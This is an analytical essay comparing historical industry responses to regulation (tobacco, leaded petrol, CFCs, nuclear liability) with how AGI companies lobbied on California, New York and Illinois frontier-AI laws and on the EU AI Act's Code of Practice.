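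The AEC was also responsible for promoting the industry it regulated. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts found too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, on the understanding that the owners would answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. Walker (2000) writes in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* that officials feared that excessive rules would discourage investment and that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States.

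The nuclear industry fought for government protection from liability for accidents. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than any other industry could obtain, but a serious accident might cost far more. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois unless the government provided protection. Consolidated Edison said that without it, the company would finish its plant near New York City but not load the fuel. A Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection, according to Multinational Monitor (1986).

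Congress gave the nuclear industry most of what it wanted. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, added $500 million of government coverage to the private insurance and capped the industry's liability at the total. Walker calls the $500 million figure rather arbitrary. A study for the AEC that year had estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause $7 billion in property damage, more than 12 times the liability cap. Congress could vote more money after a disaster, but victims had no guarantee that it would.

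The companies did not get everything they wanted, because Senator Clinton Anderson attached provisions that made the safety experts' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked them but accepted them to avoid endangering the bill. The law caused little delay for the industry, which had its liability limit three years after the 1954 act. Congress has extended the law several times since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The total available for victims has grown to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

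Reactors were only a small part of GE's and Westinghouse's business, which also included turbines and appliances, so both companies could leave nuclear power with little damage. That made their threats to leave believable and gave them a strong position against a government that badly wanted reactors.

### Dependence compared with other explanations

The table shows how the main companies responded. Except for the CFC estimate, the levels of dependence are judgments, because comparable revenue figures are not available for every company and date.

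| Company and rule | Dependence on the product | Substitute it could sell | Did the rule favor the largest firm? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris, FDA law of 2009 | Almost total | None of similar size | Yes, and it was the largest | Supported the law |
| Reynolds American, FDA law of 2009 | Almost total | None of similar size | Yes, at its expense | Opposed the law |
| Ethyl, lead limits of 1973 | High | None as profitable | No | Sued |
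| DuPont, lead limits of 1973 | Low | Many unrelated products | No | Sued |
| GM, lead limits of 1973 | None after 1962 | Cars that ran on unleaded fuel | No | Adapted its cars |
| DuPont, CFC treaty of 1987 | About 2% of sales | Yes, at 5 to 10 times the price | Yes | Opposed limits until 1986, then supported them |
| GE, reactor licensing and liability, 1954–57 | Low | Many unrelated products | No clear advantage | Accepted licensing, demanded a liability limit |

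How much a company depended on a product is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it fought regulation of that product. DuPont fought rules on two products it could have done without, while Philip Morris supported a law on the product that provided nearly all its income. This is less surprising if the amount of money at stake matters more than the share of the business it represents, as in the earlier example of a $1 trillion firm. Two percent of DuPont's sales was still hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

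How much a company depended on its product may be a better guide to how long it resisted regulation. Philip Morris took 46 years from the Plaza meeting to ask for FDA regulation, and DuPont took 12 from the first warning about CFCs to support limits on them. Ethyl was still in court about half a century after the first deaths from lead. But DuPont might have resisted much longer without the sudden and alarming discovery of the ozone hole. Three histories are too few to separate the effect of dependence from that of such events.

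The companies that changed sides usually had something to gain by then. DuPont could sell new chemicals, GM needed fuel that would not ruin its converters, and Philip Morris could protect its lead over smaller brands. Pressure mattered too, since DuPont feared stricter domestic rules and Liggett feared lawsuits. None of the companies in the table supported a rule that it expected to help its rivals more than itself. That fits the argument about rules that raise rivals' costs, though DuPont's long resistance shows that a company can take years to see that a rule might benefit it.

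### How closely AGI companies resemble them

Tobacco companies denied a danger that outsiders had discovered. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have themselves warned of catastrophe, so they would find it hard to claim that no serious risk exists. They could still dispute whether the tests are reliable or whether a particular rule would work, and such doubts can delay a law almost as well as doubts about the danger.

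The nuclear industry is a closer precedent for companies that speak openly about risk. Francis McCune, who ran GE's nuclear business, told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible "no matter how careful" anyone was. He wanted the government to cover losses that the companies could not insure, and he did not propose to build reactors more slowly. A company can therefore admit a danger and still ask the public to pay for it. Amodei departed from that precedent when he rejected legal protection for companies that follow AI laws, even though Anthropic faces a similar shortage of insurance and has much the same reason as GE had to want a liability limit.

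AGI companies' staff would also share the harm from an AI catastrophe, whereas a cigarette executive could protect himself by not smoking. This difference is weaker than it seems, because Ethyl and DuPont defended their products for years even though Ethyl's executives breathed the same air as everyone else and DuPont's lived under the same ozone layer. The harm in those cases was slow and small for any one person. The prospect of a sudden disaster that would kill them along with everyone else might influence AGI companies' staff more, and the employees' open letter of July 2026 suggests that it does for some.

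However, AGI companies lack a good substitute for their main product, which suggests they would be more likely to resist regulation. DuPont could offer shareholders a more profitable chemical in place of CFCs. Existing models, or systems for narrow tasks, would be a poor replacement for the future models that investors in Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for. In this respect AGI companies seem more like Ethyl than DuPont, and even more dependent on their main product than Ethyl was by the 1970s.

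A law that requires safety testing is different, because a company can replace an untested model with a tested one. The company that is best at testing might gain customers, much as DuPont expected to gain from its skill in making new chemicals. The CFC case therefore gives some reason to expect AGI companies to support safety standards, but much less reason to expect them to support lasting limits on training. It also suggests that some alternatives will appear only after a rule makes them worth paying for, since DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes when it thought the threat of regulation had passed.

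DuPont, like AGI companies now, demanded that rules also bind its foreign competitors. The American rule on spray cans had cost it sales while European producers carried on as before, so the demand was more than an excuse, and governments were able to meet it. It helped that fewer than half a dozen major companies made most CFCs and that the chemical industry already had a reliable system for reporting production. AI developers are also few, but they have no comparable shared record of what they train, and the United States' relations with China are much worse than its relations with Europe were in 1987.

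Most AGI companies cannot copy GE's threat to leave the business, because they would have little left. Their leverage comes from the government's fear that China will build powerful AI first. A similar fear of the Soviet Union made American officials in the 1950s reluctant to burden the nuclear industry. Companies that benefit from such a fear may not need to resist regulation very hard.

Delay matters more for AI than it did in the older cases. Ethyl's lawsuit held up the EPA for about two years, a small part of a seven-decade history. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two could matter, a similar delay could use up much of the time in which an AI rule would be useful.

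### Rules that companies accepted quietly

Historians tend to write about companies that fought regulation, because a company that accepts a rule and changes its product usually leaves no lawsuit or secret memo to write about. The history of tobacco is unusually detailed partly because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. Comparisons made by campaigners also tend to focus on industries that fought. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) likens AI companies' political spending to that of the crypto, oil and drug industries, which are known for spending heavily.

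Suppose 100 industries face a costly rule, and 30 fight it while 70 comply. If historians write about half of the fights and a tenth of the cases of compliance, their books will cover 15 fights and 7 cases of compliance. A reader would conclude that about two-thirds of industries resist, when only 30% do. The four histories here therefore cannot show how likely AGI companies are to resist.

Comparisons between companies in the same industry suffer less from this problem. Philip Morris and Reynolds American faced the same bill, and Ethyl and GM faced the same limits on lead, so the fame of the dispute cannot explain why the companies in each pair responded differently. But these disputes were still large enough for someone to record, and companies may behave differently over rules that attract little attention.

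DuPont also cooperated on regulation in ways that histories of famous fights leave out. In 1976, while it was defending CFCs, its chairman had a senior executive help Congress and the EPA draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Maxwell and Briscoe say required companies to pay for extensive testing of new chemicals. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to support a law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont supported progressive environmental laws while resisting specific limits on its own products. An AGI company's support for a general safety law is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an order that stopped its next model.

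## Which companies opposed the American state laws on frontier models

American states have passed several laws written for frontier models, and the AGI companies lobbied on most of them. Their positions allow two tests. If dependence on AGI leads to resistance, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI should have opposed these laws more than Google and Meta, which have other large businesses. And if the companies accept only rules that barely constrain them, they should have supported the stricter laws less.

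### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill applied to any developer that did business in California, so a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters.

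The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, called a safety and security protocol, before training such a model. Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and file a statement of compliance. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

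SB 1047 was not a blocking rule in the usual sense. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it had no licensing system and did not make companies ask an agency for permission. But the attorney general could ask a court for an order against a developer before anyone had been harmed, so a judge might have stopped a release.

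### Who opposed SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed.

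Meta complained in June 2024 that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests it required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also said that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release their models openly. This mattered to Meta because people had downloaded its Llama model more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and a developer cannot recall those copies or control how others change them. The version that reached the governor partly answered this complaint by requiring developers to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed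 by Silicon Valley* (2024). Meta's objection came from how it distributed its models and had little to do with its dependence on AGI.

Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup, although a Reuters report in ThePrint attributes a similar remark to Meta. Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote long letters about the bill's testing requirements but hardly mentioned its whistleblower protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, supported the bill partly because of those protections. He told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He said the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

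OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on August 21 that it supported the aim of safe frontier models but that the federal government should regulate them. It argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts. Altman had already asked the US Senate for a federal licensing system in May 2023. But of the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported, one backed the government's AI Safety Institute, one gave researchers access to AI resources and one paid for education. None would have imposed requirements on OpenAI comparable to those in SB 1047.

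OpenAI also warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and it quoted a member of Congress who thought companies might not release models there. A company that moved away but kept selling to Californians would still have had to comply. Wiener reminded critics that technology companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that the exodus had not happened.

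Investors campaigned harder than most of the developers. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter saying that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech" and that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called the claim about jail categorically false, because the criminal penalty applied to a developer who lied to the state about its model. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to shut out competition. Transformer replied that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill.

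Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI also asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign it, including people whose employers opposed it. They were a small minority of the companies' staff. The July 2026 open letter about slowing AI development had more than ten times as many signatures, though it asked for less.

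### What Anthropic asked lawmakers to change

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23 that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if lawmakers made all its proposed changes, and said it might or might not support it if they made only some. Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August.

| Part of the bill | What Anthropic asked for | What lawmakers did |
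|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Abolish it | Abolished it and gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Enforcement before any harm | Limit it to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed it, but let the attorney general still seek court orders |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Make it depend partly on the quality of the company's protocol | Agreed |
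| Penalty of perjury | Remove it | Removed it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Extend it from 72 hours to 15 days | Left it short |
| Whistleblower protections | Cover fewer complaints and exclude contractors | Left them broad |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Remove them | Kept them |

Others besides Anthropic had asked for changes. Start-up founders had attacked the perjury penalty, and developers of open models had wanted a narrower duty to shut models down. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and required "reasonable care" instead. Anthropic had criticized the earlier standard, but it isn't clear who persuaded lawmakers to change it.

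Anthropic considered the science of AI safety too immature for detailed rules, so it proposed that companies write their own protocols and share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, so it was not asking to escape responsibility. But lawsuits deter least when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, and the state would have lost most of its power to act before a disaster. Most of Anthropic's changes would have loosened the requirements on the company, so they count as resistance here, even though it gave a serious reason for them.

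On August 21, the day OpenAI came out against the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It described the text as about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and thought companies like itself could manage the burden. Its remaining concerns included the court orders, the auditing rules and the three provisions that lawmakers had kept against its wishes. This was weaker than an endorsement, but no other large developer went that far under its own name, and Anthropic's judgment gave Newsom a reason to sign.

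Anthropic predicted in the same letter that stricter rules, like those for aircraft, might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Amodei proposed rules modeled on aviation in June 2026, less than two years later. Anthropic therefore changed its position roughly when it had said it expected to, which makes it less likely that it cited immature science only to delay regulation. There was still a delay, and if Amodei is right that governments now need the power to act before a catastrophe, the agency that Anthropic asked California to drop might have been useful by 2026.

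### The votes and the veto

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. After amendments in August, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so the bill lost support among senators even though the amendments had weakened it. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, wrote that the amendments failed to address most of its core concerns, starting with developers' liability.

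The public seems to have been more favorable, though poll results depended heavily on the question. In a YouGov poll for one of the bill's sponsors, 78% of American voters supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found only 28% in favor after telling respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he began by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

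Newsom's objection to size cannot have been his whole reason for vetoing SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 covers fewer companies than SB 1047 would have and requires much less of them. This does not prove that the companies persuaded Newsom, since prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed SB 1047. State lawmakers had passed that bill despite the industry's opposition.

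### From SB 53 to New York's RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and Wiener used their recommendations to draft SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the most serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These duties also cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. The law protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. It does not require an annual audit or create special liability for catastrophes.

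SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline. It requires companies to publish their plans and sets penalties for dishonesty, as Anthropic had wanted. It leaves out Anthropic's proposal for shared liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe, which was the part that would have cost Anthropic the most. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before its final votes.

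OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the European Union's voluntary code for AI models or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared OpenAI duplicate paperwork, but it would also have exempted any company with a weak federal agreement from California's rules. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

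Lawmakers' support for this bill fell as its requirements grew. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for an early version that dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing center (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). After Wiener added the duties for developers, the Senate passed it by 29 to 8.

New York's RAISE Act began as a much stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies did not need an agency's approval to release a model, but one that misjudged the risk could be fined $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The law covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models.

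Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign New York's bill for six months, while the technology industry lobbied against it. She first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a version of California's law. The eventual compromise removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that negotiators also removed an audit requirement after months of heavy influence from the industry. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to enforce the law, so New York's law is still somewhat stricter than California's.

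The compromise also limited the law's main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue is therefore exempt from those duties, though the first version would have covered it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they supported the law when Hochul signed it in December 2025. By then the ban on releases was due to be removed, so their support is little evidence of what they thought of the original. Anthropic did accept the 72-hour deadline that it had called counterproductive in 2024. OpenAI's position looks less consistent because its president, Greg Brockman, was helping fund a political network that planned to campaign against Alex Bores, one of the law's two main sponsors.

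### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois enacted the most demanding of these laws in July 2026. SB 315 closely follows the laws in California and New York and defines a catastrophic risk in almost the same words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) says New York already requires a single audit, but two law firms that compared the laws disagree. Latham & Watkins (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) both found no equivalent duty in California or New York.

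OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while the legislature was considering it. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. The NYU center says that the rest of the technology lobby fought it fiercely. TechNet, an industry group, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Google and Meta were silent, but they may not have accepted the audits, since trade groups were opposing the bill.

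The audits are less demanding than they may sound, because an auditor checks a company only against its own framework. If a company promises to test every model for its ability to help make a biological weapon and skips the test once, it could fail its audit. A company that promises only to "consider" such tests and never runs any could pass. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to promise less, although publishing a vague framework might embarrass it.

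Supporting the audits has not yet burdened OpenAI or Anthropic. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement a year later, so no company has had to open its records to an auditor. The maximum fine, $3 million for a repeated violation, is less than Anthropic earns in half an hour at its third-quarter rate. The main burden would be the auditor's access and any public embarrassment that followed.

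California acted on part of TechNet's complaint in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to approve and supervise expert organizations that verify the safety of AI systems, with criteria for choosing them due by 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. This resembles the system of private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020. Because the two laws mainly regulate auditors, a developer's position on them would be weaker evidence of its attitude to regulation of its own models. The AGI companies' positions on these laws are also much less well documented than their positions on SB 1047.

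### The Illinois bill that would have limited liability

OpenAI supported another Illinois bill in 2026 that would have made it harder to sue a developer after a catastrophe. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, in February. It defined critical harm to include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill would have protected a developer from claims over such harm if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Wired reported OpenAI's support, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

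Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness. Suppose a developer publishes the right reports but carelessly releases a model that helps someone injure 60 people. The victims could sue under ordinary law. If the same carelessness injured 150 people, the bill would protect the developer. The protection would start when the harm became catastrophic, which is when other people most need the company to have been careful.

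When Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, it also guaranteed money for victims. Under SB 3444, companies would get protection from liability in return for reports, with no guaranteed compensation for victims.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026). That bill would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans, created a system for reporting incidents, and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass and set a "very low" bar. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is still useful evidence that it wanted more than consistent rules across the country, since consistency didn't require reducing its liability for carelessness. OpenAI may have expected the reporting duty to do more for safety than lawsuits would,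 but it could have supported both the duty and full liability.

### Did the most dependent companies oppose most?

The table shows the positions the companies took in their own names. "Unclear" means that a company's position is not well documented; the company may have accepted the law or opposed it through a trade group.

| Law or bill | Strongest duty on developers | Maximum penalty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
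|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, with yearly audits | 30% of the model's computing cost, plus damages | Asked for changes, then judged benefits likely to exceed costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favor |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million | Supported | Asked for other agreements to count instead | Unclear | Called it a positive step after the signing | Unclear |
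| RAISE Act, New York (2025, as amended) | Publish a detailed framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $3 million, cut from $30 million | Supported | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Yearly outside audit, from 2028 | $3 million | Supported | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | None comparable, since they mainly regulate auditors | Not comparable | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
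| SB 3444, Illinois (2026, proposed) | Publish reports in return for protection from lawsuits | Loss of that protection | Backed a rival bill | Supported | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The companies most dependent on AGI were not the strongest opponents of SB 1047, the only bill on which all five companies' positions are known. Google and Meta fought the bill even though they could easily have survived it. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on future models to a similar degree but took different sides. Musk's xAI, which then had little business besides AI, sided with Anthropic.

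This result counts against the argument from dependence, but five companies are too few to settle the question. There are ten ways to choose three opponents from five companies, and three of those ways include both of the diversified companies, Google and Meta. If dependence had no influence, there would therefore be a 30% chance of finding both among the opponents. There would also be a 10% chance of the result that would best fit the argument, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI opposed and the other two in favor.

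Whether a company was leading or catching up explains the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic somewhat better. OpenAI was the best-known leader in 2024 and had the most to lose from a rule that slowed everyone, while Anthropic and xAI were trying to catch up. But Meta was also behind, and it opposed the bill. Anthropic still supported state laws in 2026, after it had become a leader itself. The beliefs of particular people may matter more than either explanation suggests, since Musk and Anthropic's founders had worried publicly about AI disasters before their AI companies were worth much.

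The theory that big companies want rules to keep out small ones also fits SB 1047 poorly. The bill exempted almost every start-up, so it would have done little to protect the leaders from small firms, and three of the largest developers opposed it. A weaker version, in which companies shape the rules they expect to live under, fits later events well. SB 53 follows much of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, New York rewrote its law to resemble SB 53, and Illinois used both laws as models.

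### Did support fall as the laws demanded more?

The most demanding bill, SB 1047, had the least support. It combined liability, audits and enforcement before any harm, and it is the only bill that AGI companies are known to have opposed in their own names. OpenAI later supported laws that included audits but had much smaller fines and no special liability for catastrophes. This is roughly what the argument from dependence predicts, because the later laws would hardly affect a company's chance of keeping its lead.

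Among the later laws, however, support did not fall as the requirements became stricter. Illinois's law is stricter than New York's, and New York's is stricter than California's, yet Anthropic supported all three. OpenAI asked for a way around California's law but gave its clearest support to Illinois's. One reason may be that each new law added little to the cost of compliance, since a company that has written a framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois. Anthropic has also said that Congress should build on the state laws. Its support for three similar laws is therefore closer to one decision than to three separate ones.

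The bills are also hard to compare because the strictest came first, when models were weaker and few politicians were worried about them. OpenAI might have opposed SB 53 just as firmly in 2024, and it might support something like SB 1047 now that it has called for mandatory national rules. No state has put a bill like SB 1047 to the same companies again, so nobody can tell how much their positions depended on the bills' demands and how much on what changed over two years.

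None of these laws gives an agency the power to approve or forbid a model, so the companies' support for them is weak evidence of how they would respond to one that did. New York came closest, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban was dropped before it could take effect, after private negotiations, and it isn't clear which companies asked for what.

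## Lobbying and compliance in the European Union

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and a regulator began enforcing the Act's rules on AI models in August 2026. The companies' record in Europe covers the law from its early drafts to its enforcement, so it offers some evidence of whether they stopped resisting once the law had passed. Companies can lobby to weaken a law before lawmakers adopt it or to delay its requirements afterwards, and if neither works, they still have to decide whether to obey.

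### What the Act requires of model developers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, report serious incidents, and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category, and Anthropic used the same threshold in its June 2026 proposal.

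Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, which are AI products for sensitive purposes such as hiring or marking exams. Their makers must meet strict requirements, including traceability and human oversight.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter rate for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, nearly 700 times the largest fine under the Illinois law. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but the Commission can order them to withdraw it from the European market. This power makes the Act closer to a blocking rule than any of the American state laws.

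### OpenAI's requests and Altman's threat to leave

OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The staff were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk, according to the official record, which Perrigo (2023) obtained through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

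In the paper, OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

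The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. Parliament created a category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported, rather than treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also left out the amendment on human-like output. A policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The law the EU adopted in 2024 also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

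OpenAI's influence on this result is hard to measure, because Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing. The Commission's 2021 draft had also contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. The adopted law restricts OpenAI more than that draft would have, but less than the amendments OpenAI opposed.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since the developer of a general model cannot examine every use of it as closely as a company that sells a single hiring tool. But the developer is usually best placed to test the model for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI did not propose stricter testing. A Commission official who knew about the 2022 meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

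In May 2023, the same month he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI would have lost access to a market of about 450 million people, so lawmakers had good reason to doubt that it would go. Meta did keep a new image-interpreting model out of the EU in July 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute was over privacy law.

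### The campaign for codes of conduct

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding duties on foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which both develop such models, had lobbied for the law to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers.

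The three governments mostly failed. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for every general-purpose model and additional duties for models with systemic risk. Developers that release their models openly won an exemption from some of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. Codes remained in the law, but only as a way for companies to show that they comply with it.

Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha is an AGI company as defined here, so their lobbying is weak evidence on whether dependence on AGI leads to resistance. It shows that a government may resist regulation on a company's behalf when it hopes the company will become a national champion. If the three governments had succeeded, OpenAI and Google would also have escaped binding duties, without having to ask.

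### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act left most of the practical detail to a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

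Companies lobbied while the experts were writing the draft. In February 2025, Google called it a step in the wrong direction and objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing, while Meta said it would not sign the draft as it stood. Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that separate workshops with the experts gave model developers better access than other participants.

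The effect of the lobbying is hard to determine. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the planned performance indicators, which could have given the AI Office numbers to check, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. It contained 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk, while the final Code has 12. The experts merged some commitments, so the lower number overstates the change. The final Code kept outside testing despite Google's objection, but it allows exceptions.

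The table shows which chapters of the Code each of the five AGI companies had signed by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and what each company said about it in 2025.

| Company | Chapters signed | Its stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three | The Code advances principles that Anthropic has long supported |
| OpenAI | All three | Europe should now put more effort into building AI than regulating it |
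| Google | All three | The Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe |
| xAI | Safety and security only | The copyright terms overreach, and other parts harm innovation |
| Meta | None | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes well beyond the Act |

Dependence on AGI is a poor explanation of which companies signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on AGI far more, signed the whole code. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, two years after they had opposed binding rules on AI models.

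Meta must still comply with the Act, although it refused to sign the Code. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta could therefore reject the Code and still obey the Act, and its complaint that the Code demands more than the Act was at least a reason to comply in another way. xAI, which signed only part of the Code, is also still bound by the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

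### What a signature shows

The European Commission promises less paperwork and more legal certainty to companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI than to those that prove compliance by other means. Signing may therefore be the easiest way to comply with a law that applies whether or not a company signs, and it does not show that the company would have supported the law.

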